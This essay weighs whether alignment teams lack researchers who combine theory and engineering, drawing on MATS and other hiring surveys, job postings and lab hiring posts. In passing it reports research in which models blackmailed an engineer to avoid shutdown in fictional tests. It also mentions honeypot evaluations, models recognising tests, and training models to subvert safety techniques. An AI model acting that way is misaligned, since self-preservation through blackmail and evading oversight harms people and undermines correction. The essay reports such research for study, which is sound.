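# Whether researchers fluent in both theory and engineering are the bottleneck in alignment

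## Research skills in alignment and what makes one of them a bottleneck

AI alignment research is the study of how to make AI systems act as the people responsible for them intend, and how to notice when they do not. Researchers do this work at frontier labs (the companies that train the most capable models, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI), non-profits, universities and government institutes. The work is varied, even within one Anthropic job advertisement, *Research Engineer / Scientist, Alignment Science*, which covers developing methods to keep models honest once they outperform people and harmless under adversarial conditions, and deliberately creating misaligned models to study how such faults arise.

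People who run alignment teams disagree about which kind of colleague they lack most. Some want researchers who can both reason about theory and build experiments. Others want strong engineers, people with good judgement about which problems to work on, or senior staff who can supervise. Part of the disagreement is about words, since "theory" can mean mathematics or something much looser, and people often call any shortage a "bottleneck".

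### One project from question to result

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn et al., 2026) describes a project at Anthropic in enough detail to follow each step. Earlier research at the company had shown that models from across the industry, including Anthropic's own Claude 4 models, sometimes behaved very badly in fictional dilemmas, for instance by blackmailing an engineer to avoid a shutdown.

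The team asked why the blackmail happened and what sort of training would also prevent misbehaviour in situations that nobody had tested. They saw the blackmail as one sign of a much broader failure, and thought that training a model directly on similar scenarios would probably stop the blackmail without removing its cause. They then set out three possible explanations. Training meant to make Claude helpful and harmless might have rewarded the behaviour by accident. Training for other abilities might have produced it as a side effect. Or the safety training might have been too narrow. Nearly all of it was ordinary chat, so a model acting on its own with software tools might fall back on what it had absorbed from its first training on huge amounts of text, including science fiction about treacherous AIs. All of this is conceptual work that the team could do without running or training a model.

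To test the explanations, the team needed a change to the training that would produce different results depending on which one was true. If the gap in safety training was to blame, changing only what the model had read about AIs should improve its behaviour. So they generated fictional stories in which an AI acts well, none of them specifically about blackmail, and trained a model on them. They then gave it the same general chat training as a comparison model that hadn't been trained on the stories. They also put four versions of a smaller model through reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, to see whether this later training would erase the gains, as it should have if it had been causing the problem. Designing such a test requires understanding the explanation well enough to work out what it predicts, and the training process well enough to know which parts one can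 change separately.

Someone then has to build and run the experiments. In one set, the team used Claude to generate tens of thousands of scenarios resembling the tests, filtered the model's responses, trained on them and measured how often the resulting model misbehaved. Training on about 10,000 transcripts of an assistant resisting temptation lowered the rate only from 22% to 15%. When the team added instructions that led the assistant to reason about its values while producing the transcripts, then removed those instructions before training, the rate fell to about 3%. A different dataset, in which a user faces the ethical dilemma and the assistant only gives advice, did as well with 3 million tokens (fragments of text, roughly words) as the scenarios resembling the tests did with about 85 million. Work like this needs a lot of software. In *AI Safety Needs Great Engineers* (2021), Andy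 Jones estimated that experiments on large models rely on hundreds of thousands to millions of lines of custom code.

Kutasov and colleagues then had to interpret the drop from 15% to 3%. Both sets of transcripts showed good behaviour, so they concluded that reasons teach a model more than examples of conduct do. They also tested the advice dataset by leaving out steps in its production. Misbehaviour was 2%, within the margin of error, when they skipped polishing the users' questions, but rose to 19% when they skipped rewriting the answers to fit Anthropic's statement of Claude's values. The gains from the stories and related documents persisted through reinforcement learning, and the team judged the gap in safety training largely responsible for the original blackmail. Further research could ask why teaching through documents worked better than teaching through chat, which they could not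 explain, or whether harmful behaviour occurs in scenarios outside their tests, which they could not rule out.

This work has eleven authors. A team needs all the skills in the chain, but that doesn't mean any one member does. People disagree about how well specialists can hand work to one another, particularly between the explanation and the test.

### Conceptual work, mathematics and research taste

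Conceptual work is reasoning about what could go wrong with AI systems, which questions matter and what would count as a solution. Empirical work is building and running experiments on AI models. A hybrid researcher can do both to a professional standard.

Mathematical theory is only one part of conceptual work. The blackmail project depended on careful reasoning about causes and used no theorems. Other projects need mathematics, such as attempts to define agency formally or to say how a reasoner should handle uncertainty about logical facts. An employer who asks for "theory" may therefore want a mathematician or someone who can think clearly about why a model misbehaves, and the two could have quite different training.

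In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, Carlsmith draws the line differently, by how other people can check the work. Empirical alignment research resembles ordinary science because experiments constrain its claims. Mathematics is grouped with it, since people can reliably tell whether a proof is correct. Research is conceptual when the only way to check it is to think and argue about it. Einstein's relativity does not count as conceptual on this definition, despite the depth of its ideas, because experiment and mathematics could test it. Carlsmith still counts several attempts to formalise agency and logical uncertainty as conceptual. That seems right, because a proof can establish what follows from a definition of agency without showing whether the definition captures anything that matters in a real system.

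How easily work can be checked also affects hiring. A manager can see within days whether an engineer's code runs, but may not know for years whether a threat model (an account of how an AI system might cause harm) was worth pursuing. A team can therefore be short of good conceptual work without knowing it.

Research taste is a separate skill. MATS, a mentorship programme that trains alignment researchers and interviews employers about whom they need, describes it as the ability to identify promising directions, scope projects appropriately and set priorities without constant guidance. Taste matters at every step of a project. In the blackmail project, the team showed it by choosing a quick training method for most of the experiments, which let them try many versions of the data, and by continuing to work after a disappointing 15% result instead of writing it up. A person can have taste with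 little interest in theory. In their 2024 interviews for MATS, yams, Jones and colleagues found that strong experimenters can develop it by running many experiments and talking extensively with others in the field. A good theorist may also lack taste and pick projects that lead nowhere.

### Job titles

Job titles only loosely match these skills. *The AI Roles Continuum* (Piskala, 2026) draws on public job descriptions at large AI companies. Research scientists there typically have a doctorate and a publication record, and employers expect original ideas and enough programming skill to test them. Research engineers usually don't need a doctorate. They turn ideas into running code, set up large training runs and build tools for other researchers, though many also contribute ideas and co-author papers.

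Researchers and engineers used to work more separately. Researchers made prototypes and tossed them "over the wall" for engineers to clean up, in the words of Andy Jones, who worked at Anthropic. Jones argued that large models had ended this arrangement because even a prototype now required serious engineering. Some employers have since merged the titles. An earlier Anthropic careers page, *Join the team*, listed all research and engineering hires as Member of Technical Staff. Google DeepMind used the same phrase in 2026 when hiring for its AGI Safety and Alignment team, and explained that some members would be more like engineers and others more like scientists. The team's researchers have to be fairly skilled engineers, and some of its posts depend more on engineering than on research experience.

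Job titles can mislead in either direction. The *Research Scientist* post advertised by the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a non-profit, included building the tools to train and evaluate models, which would be an engineer's task elsewhere. Anthropic's Alignment Science advertisement was for someone who could claim to be "both a scientist and an engineer". But the company wanted significant experience in software, machine learning or research engineering, and only some familiarity with AI safety research, so counting that post as demand for a hybrid researcher would overstate the case.

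On the earlier page, Anthropic described its candidates as "strongly bimodal" in engineering and research experience, and it designed its interviews accordingly. The remark is about experience, not ability, and it may be out of date. The company's current page, *Shape how AI meets the world*, omits it but still says that engineers do lots of research and researchers do lots of engineering. Even so, the remark suggests that employers who merge the two titles into a hybrid role often get applicants who are strong in either research or engineering, but not both.

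### What counts as a bottleneck

A skill is the bottleneck if hiring one more person who has it would raise useful output more than hiring someone with any other skill. This depends on who is already on the team. For example, a team may be unable to work without engineers but still gain almost nothing from hiring another one.

Vacancies are a poor measure of which skill is the bottleneck. A team with twenty engineers and two people who set its direction will advertise for engineers more often because of ordinary turnover, even if a third person to set direction would add more. A bottleneck may also produce no vacancy. In late 2025 MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders, and found that internal limits on headcount had stopped some larger organisations from growing when they clearly had the capacity.

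A position that stays open for months is not necessarily the one holding a team back, because it may require a rare combination of skills that would add little. yams and colleagues reported that it is nearly impossible to hire people from outside the field who already reason well about AI safety, but that few organisations wanted more such people unless they had a strong record of ideas.

Anthropic offered a base salary of $315,000 to $340,000 for its Alignment Science post. A salary like that partly reflects what other technology companies would pay the same person, so it doesn't directly measure how much alignment research the next recruit would produce. Pay still matters because a team with a fixed budget should compare the extra output it gets per dollar, and two cheaper hires may produce more than one expensive one.

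The answer also depends on whether one means the output of a single organisation or of the whole field. Employers told MATS that they mostly wanted people who could quickly run experiments on existing lines of research. MATS thought the field might gain more from people who start new ones. Both could be right, since an organisation built around one agenda has limited use for a second agenda.

### An illustration with invented numbers

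Suppose that every completed experiment needs a good question, a design that could answer it, and someone to build and run it. A team's monthly output is then the smallest of its three capacities:

completed experiments = min(questions, designs, builds)

Each month, the team finds 8 good questions, can turn 4 of them into designs, and could build 10 experiments, so it completes 4 experiments. An extra engineer would raise building capacity to 13, and an extra thinker would raise the number of questions to 10, but output would stay at 4 with either. A hybrid researcher who produces 2 more designs would raise output to 6.

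The table repeats the exercise for two other teams. One has a design capacity of 12, so it runs out of questions. The other has the same design capacity but can build only 3 experiments a month.

| Questions | Designs | Builds | Completed now | With an engineer (+3 builds) | With a thinker (+2 questions) | With a hybrid (+2 designs) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 4 | 10 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 6 |
| 8 | 12 | 10 | 8 | 8 | 10 | 8 |
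| 8 | 12 | 3 | 3 | 6 | 3 | 3 |

Hybrid researchers are the bottleneck only where the step between theory and experiment limits output. Even there, adding more of them eventually stops helping. In the team that starts with 4 designs, a second hybrid would raise output from 6 to 8, but a third would add nothing because the team would have no questions left.

The arithmetic also suggests looking in a real team for work piling up before one step and people waiting for work after it. yams and colleagues found something like this at frontier labs in 2024, where safety teams had a large backlog of experiments they wanted to run and of questions nobody had yet formulated as experiments. The unformulated questions point to a shortage of experiment design, while the waiting experiments point to a shortage of people or computing power to run them. A team can have both backlogs at once, and knowing that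 they exist is not enough to determine which one slows the team more.

The model assigns each person to one step, so it understates the value of a hybrid, who could move to building when designs are plentiful. It also treats all experiments as equally valuable. Someone with good research taste might help the team a lot by replacing two dull questions with two important ones, but the total would still be 4.

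Supervision is also missing. Employers told MATS that each senior researcher can mentor only a limited number of juniors before quality suffers. Suppose the first team's new engineer is inexperienced, and the designers produce one fewer design a month because they are guiding this person. Building capacity rises to 13, but designs fall to 3, so the team completes 3 experiments instead of the previous 4.

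## What hiring managers said in surveys from 2024 to 2026

Few teams publish how many questions, designs or experiments they can manage in a month, so most of the evidence about which staff they lack comes from asking hiring managers. MATS asked them in early 2024 and again in late 2025, and both times technical teams mostly wanted experimenters. Two other organisations asked a wider range of employers and heard more about the need for managers, policy specialists and people who can work without supervision.

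### Three kinds of researcher

The 2024 study began as a test of a claim MATS staff often heard, that AI safety mainly lacked research leadership. In it, yams and colleagues held 31 anonymous interviews, lasting from 30 minutes to two hours, with senior researchers, heads of organisations, funders, strategists, social scientists and policy experts. The team distilled three archetypes from the notes.

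A Connector is a strong conceptual thinker, such as Paul Christiano, Buck Shlegeris, Evan Hubinger or Alex Turner, who links theory to current experiments. Most Connectors know enough to design and run experiments, but they use their own theoretical models to choose among experiments and agendas. They often spend a long time absorbing other people's ideas before they produce anything useful.

An Iterator is a strong empiricist who runs many experiments in quick succession. Ethan Perez is the main example, and others include Neel Nanda, Chris Olah and Dan Hendrycks. Experienced Iterators confidently predict how an experiment will turn out, and can act on the result without first working it into a theory.

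An Amplifier is a technically competent person whose main strengths are managing and communicating. yams and colleagues named no researchers as examples, but said Amplifiers run most organisations that train and support researchers, including MATS.

Few people fit only one type, and the differences tend to fade with experience. So an employer who asks for an experienced Iterator may also expect much of a Connector's judgement.

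### What employers wanted in 2024

yams and colleagues ranked needs for three kinds of employer and for independent research, which depends on grants.

| Type of organisation | First priority | Second priority | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety teams at frontier labs | Iterators | Amplifiers | A large backlog of experiments |
| Technical organisations with fewer than 10 full-time staff | Iterators | Machine-learning engineers | The founder already supplies the ideas |
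| Technical organisations with 10 to 30 full-time staff | Amplifiers | Iterators | Growing teams need managers |
| Independent research | Iterators | Connectors | Funders prefer established directions |

Frontier labs most wanted experienced Iterators who could plan and carry out a series of experiments. Nearly all their posts also required very strong software skills, because new staff have to navigate enormous existing codebases.

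Organisations began to need Amplifiers as they approached about 20 staff. Several growing organisations would have liked Amplifiers with research vision and taste, but had noticed that people with strong vision tended to be worse at compromise. They prioritised cooperation because their existing leaders could supply the direction.

University researchers also mostly wanted Iterators, but they rated Connectors more highly than labs and small organisations did. Universities value work that connects today's models to the older literature on artificial intelligence, which requires someone who knows both.

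Funders of independent researchers had plenty of talented applicants, but they wanted more proposals on a few promising existing directions and fewer speculative new agendas. From this, yams and colleagues inferred that these funders would prefer independent researchers to work as Iterators, so the last row of the table is partly their interpretation.

Demand for Connectors was low almost everywhere. Most small organisations start with one Connector, who hires a team to pursue a particular idea, and a second may want to pursue a different one. One interviewee, asked whether their organisation could use another "big ideas" guy, said that plenty of them "don't actually have very good ideas". Many inexperienced would-be Connectors were applying to MATS and similar programmes, so the field may have been attracting more of them than it could employ.

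One of the study's authors wrote in a comment that many interviewees had said something like "I want 50 more iterators, 10 amplifiers to manage them, and 1-2 connectors." Since the interviewees worked on different agendas, the author thought each agenda could probably absorb more than 100 Iterators if it had enough managers and money.

### What had changed by late 2025

John Teichman conducted all 23 interviews for the MATS follow-up and wrote the report, which found that technical organisations still strongly preferred Iterators. Ryan Kidd, who runs MATS with a co-director and helped write the 2024 study, repeated this in a January 2026 podcast interview, The Cognitive Revolution's *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*. He told Iterators that they were "still the main thing everyone wants to hire".

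Teichman called research taste perhaps the most essential and elusive skill to cultivate. It also seems hard to detect. Employers complained that three-month fellowships were often too short to tell independent researchers from people who do well only under close supervision.

The follow-up distinguished between researchers at frontier labs, who test new approaches to safety, and implementers, who put those approaches into the company's products. Implementers have to reduce harmful outputs without making the model worse at following instructions, writing code or getting facts right. Outsiders can't practise this work, and it usually requires years of software experience in industry. The labs fill most implementation jobs from their existing engineering staff, so they could be short of engineers for safety work without advertising for any.

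The biggest change from 2024 was that the follow-up found a shortage of senior people who could supervise juniors to be a major constraint on technical organisations in general. In 2024, yams and colleagues had found the claim about research leadership only partly true, and mostly in mid-sized organisations. In the follow-up, these organisations responded to the shortage by hiring only people who would need little guidance, and they gave more weight to a recommendation from a colleague who had worked with the candidate than to credentials, interviews or publications. Kidd similarly said on The Cognitive Revolution that employers had money and vacancies, but few applicants were good enough to justify the extra management.

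Organisations could still request iterators most often even if supervisors were scarcer. An organisation that wants 20 more iterators but can supervise only three will still say it needs iterators if an interviewer asks whom it would like to hire.

### Surveys beyond technical research

For *Survey results* (2025), from the career advice non-profit 80,000 Hours, Conor Barnes and Benjamin Todd surveyed 38 people running leading organisations that work on making artificial general intelligence go well. They asked what sort of people these organisations would hire in the coming years, how people could acquire the skills needed, and which qualities were hardest to find in applicants.

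Respondents said the hardest people to find were good chiefs of staff, people with policy experience, Mandarin speakers, and European citizens who knew about AI. None of these is a technical research profile. Respondents thought one to three years of relevant experience plus a short course or fellowship could be enough for many jobs, but they excluded technical research from this advice.

The results probably differ from those of MATS largely because of the question asked. A Mandarin speaker with a background in AI safety can be very hard to find even if an organisation needs only one, whereas a lab may find ten decent experimenters and still want forty more. The respondents' roles also matter. *What 38 AI Safety Hiring Managers Told Us They're Looking For* (Barnes, 2025) calls them hiring managers in the headline but describes them in the text as people running organisations. Someone who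 runs an organisation notices the lack of a chief of staff every day, while the head of a research team might be more aware of a missing experimenter.

BlueDot, which runs courses on AI safety, spoke with more than ten hiring managers at organisations doing technical research, policy work and communications. They had most trouble finding people who could own and lead work independently and who cared deeply about the risks of AI. They wanted engineers who could turn vague requirements into a working system, even in an unfamiliar setting, and research leads who could scope questions, choose methods, organise the work and explain the findings. BlueDot's profiles of these roles are composites, so they may describe a combination of skills that no single employer asked for.

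The employers in BlueDot's survey had fewer than 50 staff each and couldn't match the salaries of big technology companies. This may help explain why they stressed motivation and wanted people who could start without much help. Their answers are close to what Teichman heard about supervision, although they covered jobs in communications and policy as well as research.

*AI safety's biggest talent gap isn't researchers*, a post from April 2026, went further and argued that one of the largest gaps was in competent generalists, such as programme managers, chiefs of staff and founders. It said that ambitious junior people were becoming researchers because there was no comparable route into these jobs. The post also announced a new training programme for generalists, run by Kairos and Constellation. Its argument is at least consistent with what the 38 leaders had said about chiefs of staff.

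### Whether anyone asked about hybrids

None of these organisations has published a question about hybrid researchers. Kidd said on The Cognitive Revolution that the interviewers in 2024 asked employers what they needed and sorted the answers into archetypes afterwards. The interviewees therefore didn't choose between a hybrid and a specialist. The request for 50 Iterators and one or two Connectors is presumably also the author's paraphrase of what people said.

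The archetypes don't isolate hybrids either. A hybrid could be classed as an experienced Iterator, the most wanted group at frontier labs, or as a Connector, the least wanted group. Experienced Iterators can often turn a loose question into an experiment, which is part of what a hybrid does. Most Connectors can run experiments, but low demand for them may not mean that hybrids aren't needed, because the question about a "big ideas" guy suggests that at least one interviewee was judging people who mainly offer ideas. After the follow-up, its author commented that labs were looking for "something more like a Connector/Iterator", but didn't say how many interviewees had said so.

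Job advertisements provide a similar measure. Zurek (2026), in *What 3,654 job postings tell us about talent needs in AI*, analysed AI safety and security posts on the 80,000 Hours job board between March 2023 and March 2026. Each post was tagged with its most important skills. Both research and software engineering were tagged in 9.9% of all posts, 17.2% of those at large AI companies, and 20.9% of those at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. At the large AI companies, 111 of the 239 posts tagged with research (46%) were also tagged with software engineering.

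Employers evidently often want one person who can do both research and engineering. The tags can't show whether they also want conceptual ability, because an Iterator with no interest in theory would suit many of these posts, and "research" can include legal or policy research. The tags also don't show how long a post stayed open. The most common tag at the companies was information security, which appeared in 48.7% of posts but isn't covered by the MATS archetypes.

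### Headcount and marginal value

A reader of the study by yams and colleagues objected that asking organisations how many Connectors they need is a bit like asking a company how many CEOs it wants. Almost any company would answer "one", but that wouldn't mean its CEO matters less than one of its fifty salespeople.

Readers therefore can't identify the bottleneck from the number of people an employer wants. Suppose an organisation can pursue only one agenda. Using invented numbers, say the first Connector adds 40 units of useful research a year, a second adds 3, and each Iterator up to the fiftieth adds 5. Anyone who adds more than 2 units is worth the salary.

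Two organisations can make almost identical hiring requests even though they have different bottlenecks. An organisation without a Connector would ask for 50 Iterators and 2 Connectors, and should hire a Connector first. An organisation whose founder is a Connector would ask for 50 Iterators and 1 Connector, but should hire an Iterator first.

The author who reported the ratio of 50 to 10 to one or two judged in the same discussion that, in interpretability (the study of what happens inside AI models), five Iterators, one Amplifier and one Connector would achieve more together than thirty Iterators. So the author wasn't treating the ratio as a measure of value.

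Even so, the interviews contain some evidence about the next hire. Small organisations usually have a founder who sets the agenda, as in the second case above, so they are probably right that another Connector would add little to their own teams. The frontier labs are harder to judge. They asked for experienced Iterators to clear their backlog of unformulated questions, but a good Connector might have helped with it.

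Demand for Connectors may also be low because good ones are hard to recognise. Most interviewees agreed that the way to assess them was for several experts to talk with the candidate at length, usually over weeks. For Iterators, yams and colleagues suggested comparing publication records or times on a standard coding test. One reader objected that papers vary greatly in the work they require, that coding tests reward speed over readable and maintainable code, and that candidates can game both. MATS accepted most of these objections in its reply.

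An employer can learn more from even an imperfect coding test than from a short conversation about someone's theory of AI risk. If most unproven Connectors contribute little and employers can't quickly tell which ones would contribute more, it makes sense to reject them all, including a few who would have been the best possible hire. This would explain why most organisations made an exception for people with a strong record.

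### Organisations that do not exist yet

Surveys of existing organisations also leave out the needs of those not yet founded. An existing company needs only one chief executive, for example, but every new company needs one too. On The Cognitive Revolution, Kidd said that people who are good at a Connector's work are usually already leading an organisation, often one they started. A successful Connector may therefore never answer a job advertisement, and other employers won't report having needed one. yams and colleagues deliberately said little about what new organisations would need, because that depends on a wider strategy for AI safety.

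Critics made a broader version of this argument on the forum LessWrong, where the study first appeared as *Talent needs in technical AI safety* (2024). They thought the title confused what current employers wanted with what alignment required. One compared research on today's models to searching under a streetlight because the light is better there. Kidd replied that "talent needs" referred to existing jobs and grants, and that the study did not try to say which ones ought to exist. MATS later changed the title to refer to safety teams and added a note that people doing theoretical work unconnected to current kinds of AI had few opportunities.

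Much of this dispute depends on how well people in the field understand how to make progress. If they understand it fairly well, their requests are a good guide for newcomers. Otherwise, some newcomers should try approaches that no current employer would pay for, and surveys of employers will underrate that work.

Funders are the one group in the 2024 study who regularly see proposals for work that doesn't exist yet, and they wanted fewer new agendas. This is evidence against a general shortage of Connectors. The critic on LessWrong suspected that funders get their impressions from the same community as everyone else, which would discourage unusual proposals and make it look as though nobody has any. Kidd doubted that even much more money would help on its own, because young researchers pursuing their own ideas also need mentors and a way to tell whether they are making progress.

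Founding an organisation also requires more than an agenda. In a discussion of *AI safety undervalues founders* (2025), one commenter pointed out that founders must constantly make decisions without a mentor to defer to, and often get no clear feedback when they are wrong. The commenter expected most attempts to start an interpretability organisation to fail, even though the agenda is established. Surveys of employers leave out organisations nobody has founded, but that doesn't show the field could use many more Connectors. It might need only a few with unusually good judgement.

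### Samples and missing counts

Kidd recalled on The Cognitive Revolution that the interviewers for the 2024 study sought the most senior person working on safety at every organisation they could find that was hiring. This left out organisations that had stopped hiring because they lacked money or managers. Kidd described the interviewees as lab leads and hiring managers, but the published study also lists social scientists, strategists and policy experts. It doesn't give the number of interviewees who were hiring for alignment teams.

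The 31 interviews covered so many groups that some rows of the ranking are probably based on only a few conversations. The ranking leaves out governance organisations because yams and colleagues weren't confident they had enough data. Teichman also had fewer interviews about governance than about technical work, and called the follow-up a synthesis of impressions, not a quantitative study.

Anonymity probably made the interviewees more candid about their employers, but it also prevents anyone from checking the rankings against particular teams. A member of Anthropic's interpretability team commented that Iterators weren't every lab's greatest need. The commenter said that the team's most important hire at the time was a manager, and thought the study also undersold research engineers. One author replied that the two accounts were compatible and that a research engineer is largely an Iterator,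 but couldn't discuss any particular organisation because of the promise of anonymity.

The published reports also leave out the counts. yams and colleagues wrote that "most" organisations were interested in Iterators and "few" in Connectors, but "most" could mean a narrow majority or nearly all of them. 80,000 Hours listed four profiles that were hard to find but didn't say how many leaders named each one. The finding about chiefs of staff would deserve much less weight if 5 of the 38 leaders had mentioned them than if 25 had.

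These sources aren't very independent of one another. In *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026), a review of the public evidence, Zurek warned that the review drew heavily on a few people and organisations, particularly Kidd and MATS. Most of those who ran the surveys also have a practical interest in the results. BlueDot ended its post by recommending its own course as the place to start. MATS trains the researchers it asks employers about, though this also gives it a good reason to get the answer right, since its fellows need jobs.

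A reader of the MATS follow-up asked how well the 2024 findings had held up. The author replied that MATS hadn't formally assessed them, but had the impression that the archetypes remained sound while the emphasis was shifting, and that such findings were "directionally correct, but subject to change". The 2024 interviewees disagreed about future needs, so there is no shared forecast to check. In 2025, a majority of the technical organisations expected Connectors to become more valuable within two years. Readers can check that forecast in late 2027 if MATS asks a similar set of employers and publishes the counts.

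## The case for people who do both theory and engineering

Nobody has published a survey of employers about researchers who do both theory and engineering, so the case for them depends on an argument about how research gets done and on scattered remarks by people who hire. Supporters argue that alignment projects often go wrong when researchers turn an idea into an experiment, and that two specialists who each know one side will lose something when one hands the work to the other.

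### What a handover can lose

Suppose a theorist suspects that a model behaves well only when it recognises a test, and asks an engineer to compare its behaviour with and without signs of testing. The engineer runs a thousand scenarios that mention an evaluation and a thousand with those sentences deleted, and finds no difference, so the theorist drops the idea. The code worked, but the experiment didn't test the idea, because every scenario took place at an implausible company with conveniently placed secrets and the model recognised both versions as tests.

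The theorist hadn't seen how the engineer built the scenarios, and the engineer didn't know that realism mattered as much as wording. A longer written brief might not have helped, because the theorist might not have thought of realism before reading the transcripts. Someone who knew both the idea and the code would have been more likely to notice the problem on the first day.

Real projects can depend on an argument in the same way. A honeypot evaluation gives a model a tempting chance to misbehave when it appears that no one is watching. Farquhar and Shah (2026) explained in *We're hiring! (July 2026)* that their team at Google DeepMind doesn't expect these tests to matter much for today's systems or for superintelligence, but thinks they may matter for systems in between. An engineer who knew only that the team wanted honeypots might reasonably tune them to catch current models, and so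 build them for the wrong systems.

People who do both should also be able to abandon bad ideas sooner. *So you want to work on technical AI safety*, by a research lead at Timaeus, a small alignment organisation, advises newcomers to look for ways to find out quickly and with few resources whether an idea deserves their time, and for intermediate results that could rule it out. It also advises them to be able to explain how today's experiment helps the project and how the project helps the wider agenda. Testing ideas this way takes enough theory to know which early result would rule an idea out and enough engineering skill to get that result quickly. The research lead has a doctorate in combinatorics and then worked as a software engineer at startups. In their experience, every researcher at smaller organisations is some blend of scientist and engineer.

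Piskala similarly argues that AI companies in general get from idea to product faster, and learn more on the way, when people move freely between research and engineering. One example is training a model on many machines that have to keep exchanging updates. A systems engineer might speed up the exchange, while a machine-learning researcher might make it less frequent and correct for the error this causes. Someone who knows only one of these fields may never consider the other solution.

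The argument is plausible, but Piskala relied on job descriptions and company statements, and didn't measure whether teams with mixed roles are faster. The example also combines engineering with machine learning, which is probably a much more common pairing than engineering with reasoning about the dangers of future AI systems.

Research on generalists offers only limited support for this case. *From Model Design to Organizational Design* (2025), a paper on how generative AI changes organisations, cites a finding by Nagle and Teodoridis that people with more varied knowledge are better at absorbing ideas far from their own expertise. It adds that generalists do well in slower-moving fields by connecting ideas from different areas. Alignment moves quickly, so this advantage may not carry over. Knowing several subjects is also different from being able to both develop a theory and build the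 experiment.

### What hiring teams have said

Anthropic's Alignment Science team comes closest to advertising for people who do both theory and engineering. It wants recruits who can describe themselves as both scientists and engineers, and some of its listed sample projects would need both skills. In one, recruits would work out what counts as subverting the company's own safety techniques, then train language models to do it and see how well they succeed. Other projects are closer to pure engineering, such as building tools to test jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get past a model's safeguards.

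Recruits would contribute ideas and writing to papers, but Anthropic listed experience writing papers only as an advantage. Like the modest requirement for safety knowledge, this suggests that the company doesn't require recruits to have both skills already.

Farquhar and Shah say that Google DeepMind's AGI Safety and Alignment team has no single "type" of researcher in mind, but that its researchers must be fairly skilled engineers. The team bases much of its work on conceptual arguments about future AI, because its leaders expect that many findings about current systems won't apply to more dangerous ones. Together, these statements imply that a researcher there has to follow such arguments and also build things.

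The team had tested applicants for conceptual ability before. In a February 2025 hiring post, Google DeepMind gave the example of asking whether an AI assistant that learned about its own training would try to manipulate that training. The question has no correct answer, and interviewers wanted to see how candidates approached a confusing, badly specified problem. Candidates didn't need to have read hundreds of alignment papers, so the team was looking for an aptitude that an engineer with no record in theory might well have.

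In 2026, Farquhar and Shah said they especially wanted commitment to the mission, initiative and teamwork. They also acknowledged that their team's focus on future systems had probably made it late to some valuable work on present ones. Its researchers were already capable engineers, so having both skills evidently doesn't guarantee a good choice of problems.

In 2022, when DeepMind was recruiting for two earlier alignment teams, Rohin Shah, who leads the team, gave a reason for wanting both skills. An applicant asked whether a research scientist would need practical knowledge of machine learning, since many of the projects were mainly conceptual. Shah said yes, and that there would be a coding interview. Shah didn't trust someone with very little understanding of how AI systems work in practice to get the right answer through conceptual reasoning.

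But Shah could imagine hiring someone who did only passably in the machine-learning interview and rather badly in the coding one, if their past work and other interviews showed excellent conceptual reasoning. This is an argument for a minimum of practical knowledge. A theorist who has trained a few small models and regularly reads transcripts might have enough of it without being fluent in engineering. DeepMind was also recruiting people with different balances of research and software skill, and didn't expect anyone to be the best at everything.

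The most direct statement is still the comment by the late-2025 MATS report's author, who said that labs want something like a Connector and Iterator in one because they expect AI to largely replace Iterators' skills within a few years. The author added, "or at a minimum Iterators with extreme research taste". An Iterator can have excellent taste without being much of a theorist, so some labs might accept a person who isn't a hybrid.

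The meaning of "Connector" also changed. In 2024, MATS used the term for people who link theory to current experiments, but the later report describes Connectors as people who create entirely new research paradigms. Someone who is both a Connector and an Iterator could therefore be a person who invents an agenda and then carries it out, which demands far more than sound reasoning and good code.

### Whether hybrids are scarce

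A job requirement shows only that an employer thinks people without the skill would do the job badly. Anthropic conducts every interview for its Alignment Science role in Python, for example, but that isn't evidence that a shortage of Python programmers is holding back alignment. To show that a skill is scarce, one would need to know how many applicants met the requirement, how long the role stayed open, or what the employer gave up to fill it.

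Anthropic had already used the phrase about scientists and engineers in an April 2024 version of the advertisement, *Research Engineer, Alignment Science*, so it isn't a response to a recent shortage either. That same spring, safety staff at frontier labs were telling MATS that they most wanted experienced Iterators, and the phrase may just be Anthropic's way of describing one.

Anthropic raised the pay it offered for the same list of requirements from between $315,000 and $340,000 in January 2026 to between $350,000 and $500,000 in March. The bottom of the range rose by 11% and the top by 47%. The company had evidently become willing to pay much more for its strongest candidates, but competition for machine-learning engineers of every kind could have caused the increase.

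Anthropic's earlier remark that most candidates have experience mainly in research or mainly in engineering is probably the best public hint that people who do both are rare. But its advice to applicants suggests that it can manage without a ready supply of them. Anthropic tells people with an engineering background to apply as engineers, because they will do better in the interviews, and promises them as much input into the company's direction as anyone else. About half of its technical staff had no machine learning experience when they joined. The company seems content to hire people who are strong in either research or engineering and let them learn the other on the job.

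Google DeepMind's statements also point to a more general shortage. In February 2025, the company described people as by far its safety team's biggest resource bottleneck. It expected a staff increase of up to 25% to be about ten times as useful as the same percentage increase in computing power. But it was recruiting scientists and engineers under separate titles, and planned to hire more engineers at first. When 80,000 Hours asked in December 2025 which skills were hardest to find, Shah mainly described people who would implement obvious safety measures and see them through. Shah still valued conceptual ability, but didn't say the team's main shortage was of people who combine it with engineering skill.

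The low demand for Connectors in 2024 is harder to reconcile with a shortage of people who do both theory and engineering, because most Connectors can also run experiments. If that combination of skills had been the bottleneck, employers should have been competing for Connectors.

A defender of the hybrid view could reply that employers were really turning down the Connectors' agendas. According to yams and colleagues, even some highly respected Connectors might not suit a particular organisation, because their contribution would depend on whether its leaders endorsed their ideas. A hybrid who is happy to work on someone else's agenda would avoid this problem, but employers who say they lack such people may often mean experienced Iterators.

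### Hybrids or experienced researchers

The differences between the archetypes fade with experience, so a team that thinks it lacks hybrids may instead lack experienced people. yams and colleagues advised MATS to favour Iterators when selecting participants, partly on the grounds that Iterators with enough experience often do well in roles meant for Connectors. Someone who has worked in alignment for eight years may be able to do both kinds of work because they have had time to learn.

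How to fix the shortage of researchers who do both theory and engineering depends on how they come to have both skills. If most are specialists who have had time to broaden, the field can produce more of them by keeping promising specialists in work and supervising them well. If they are a distinct type, training programmes should look for people who arrive with both skills, such as mathematicians who have worked as programmers. Employers could help settle the question by saying whether they would rather hire someone with both skills and three years' experience or a specialist with eight, but none has published an answer.

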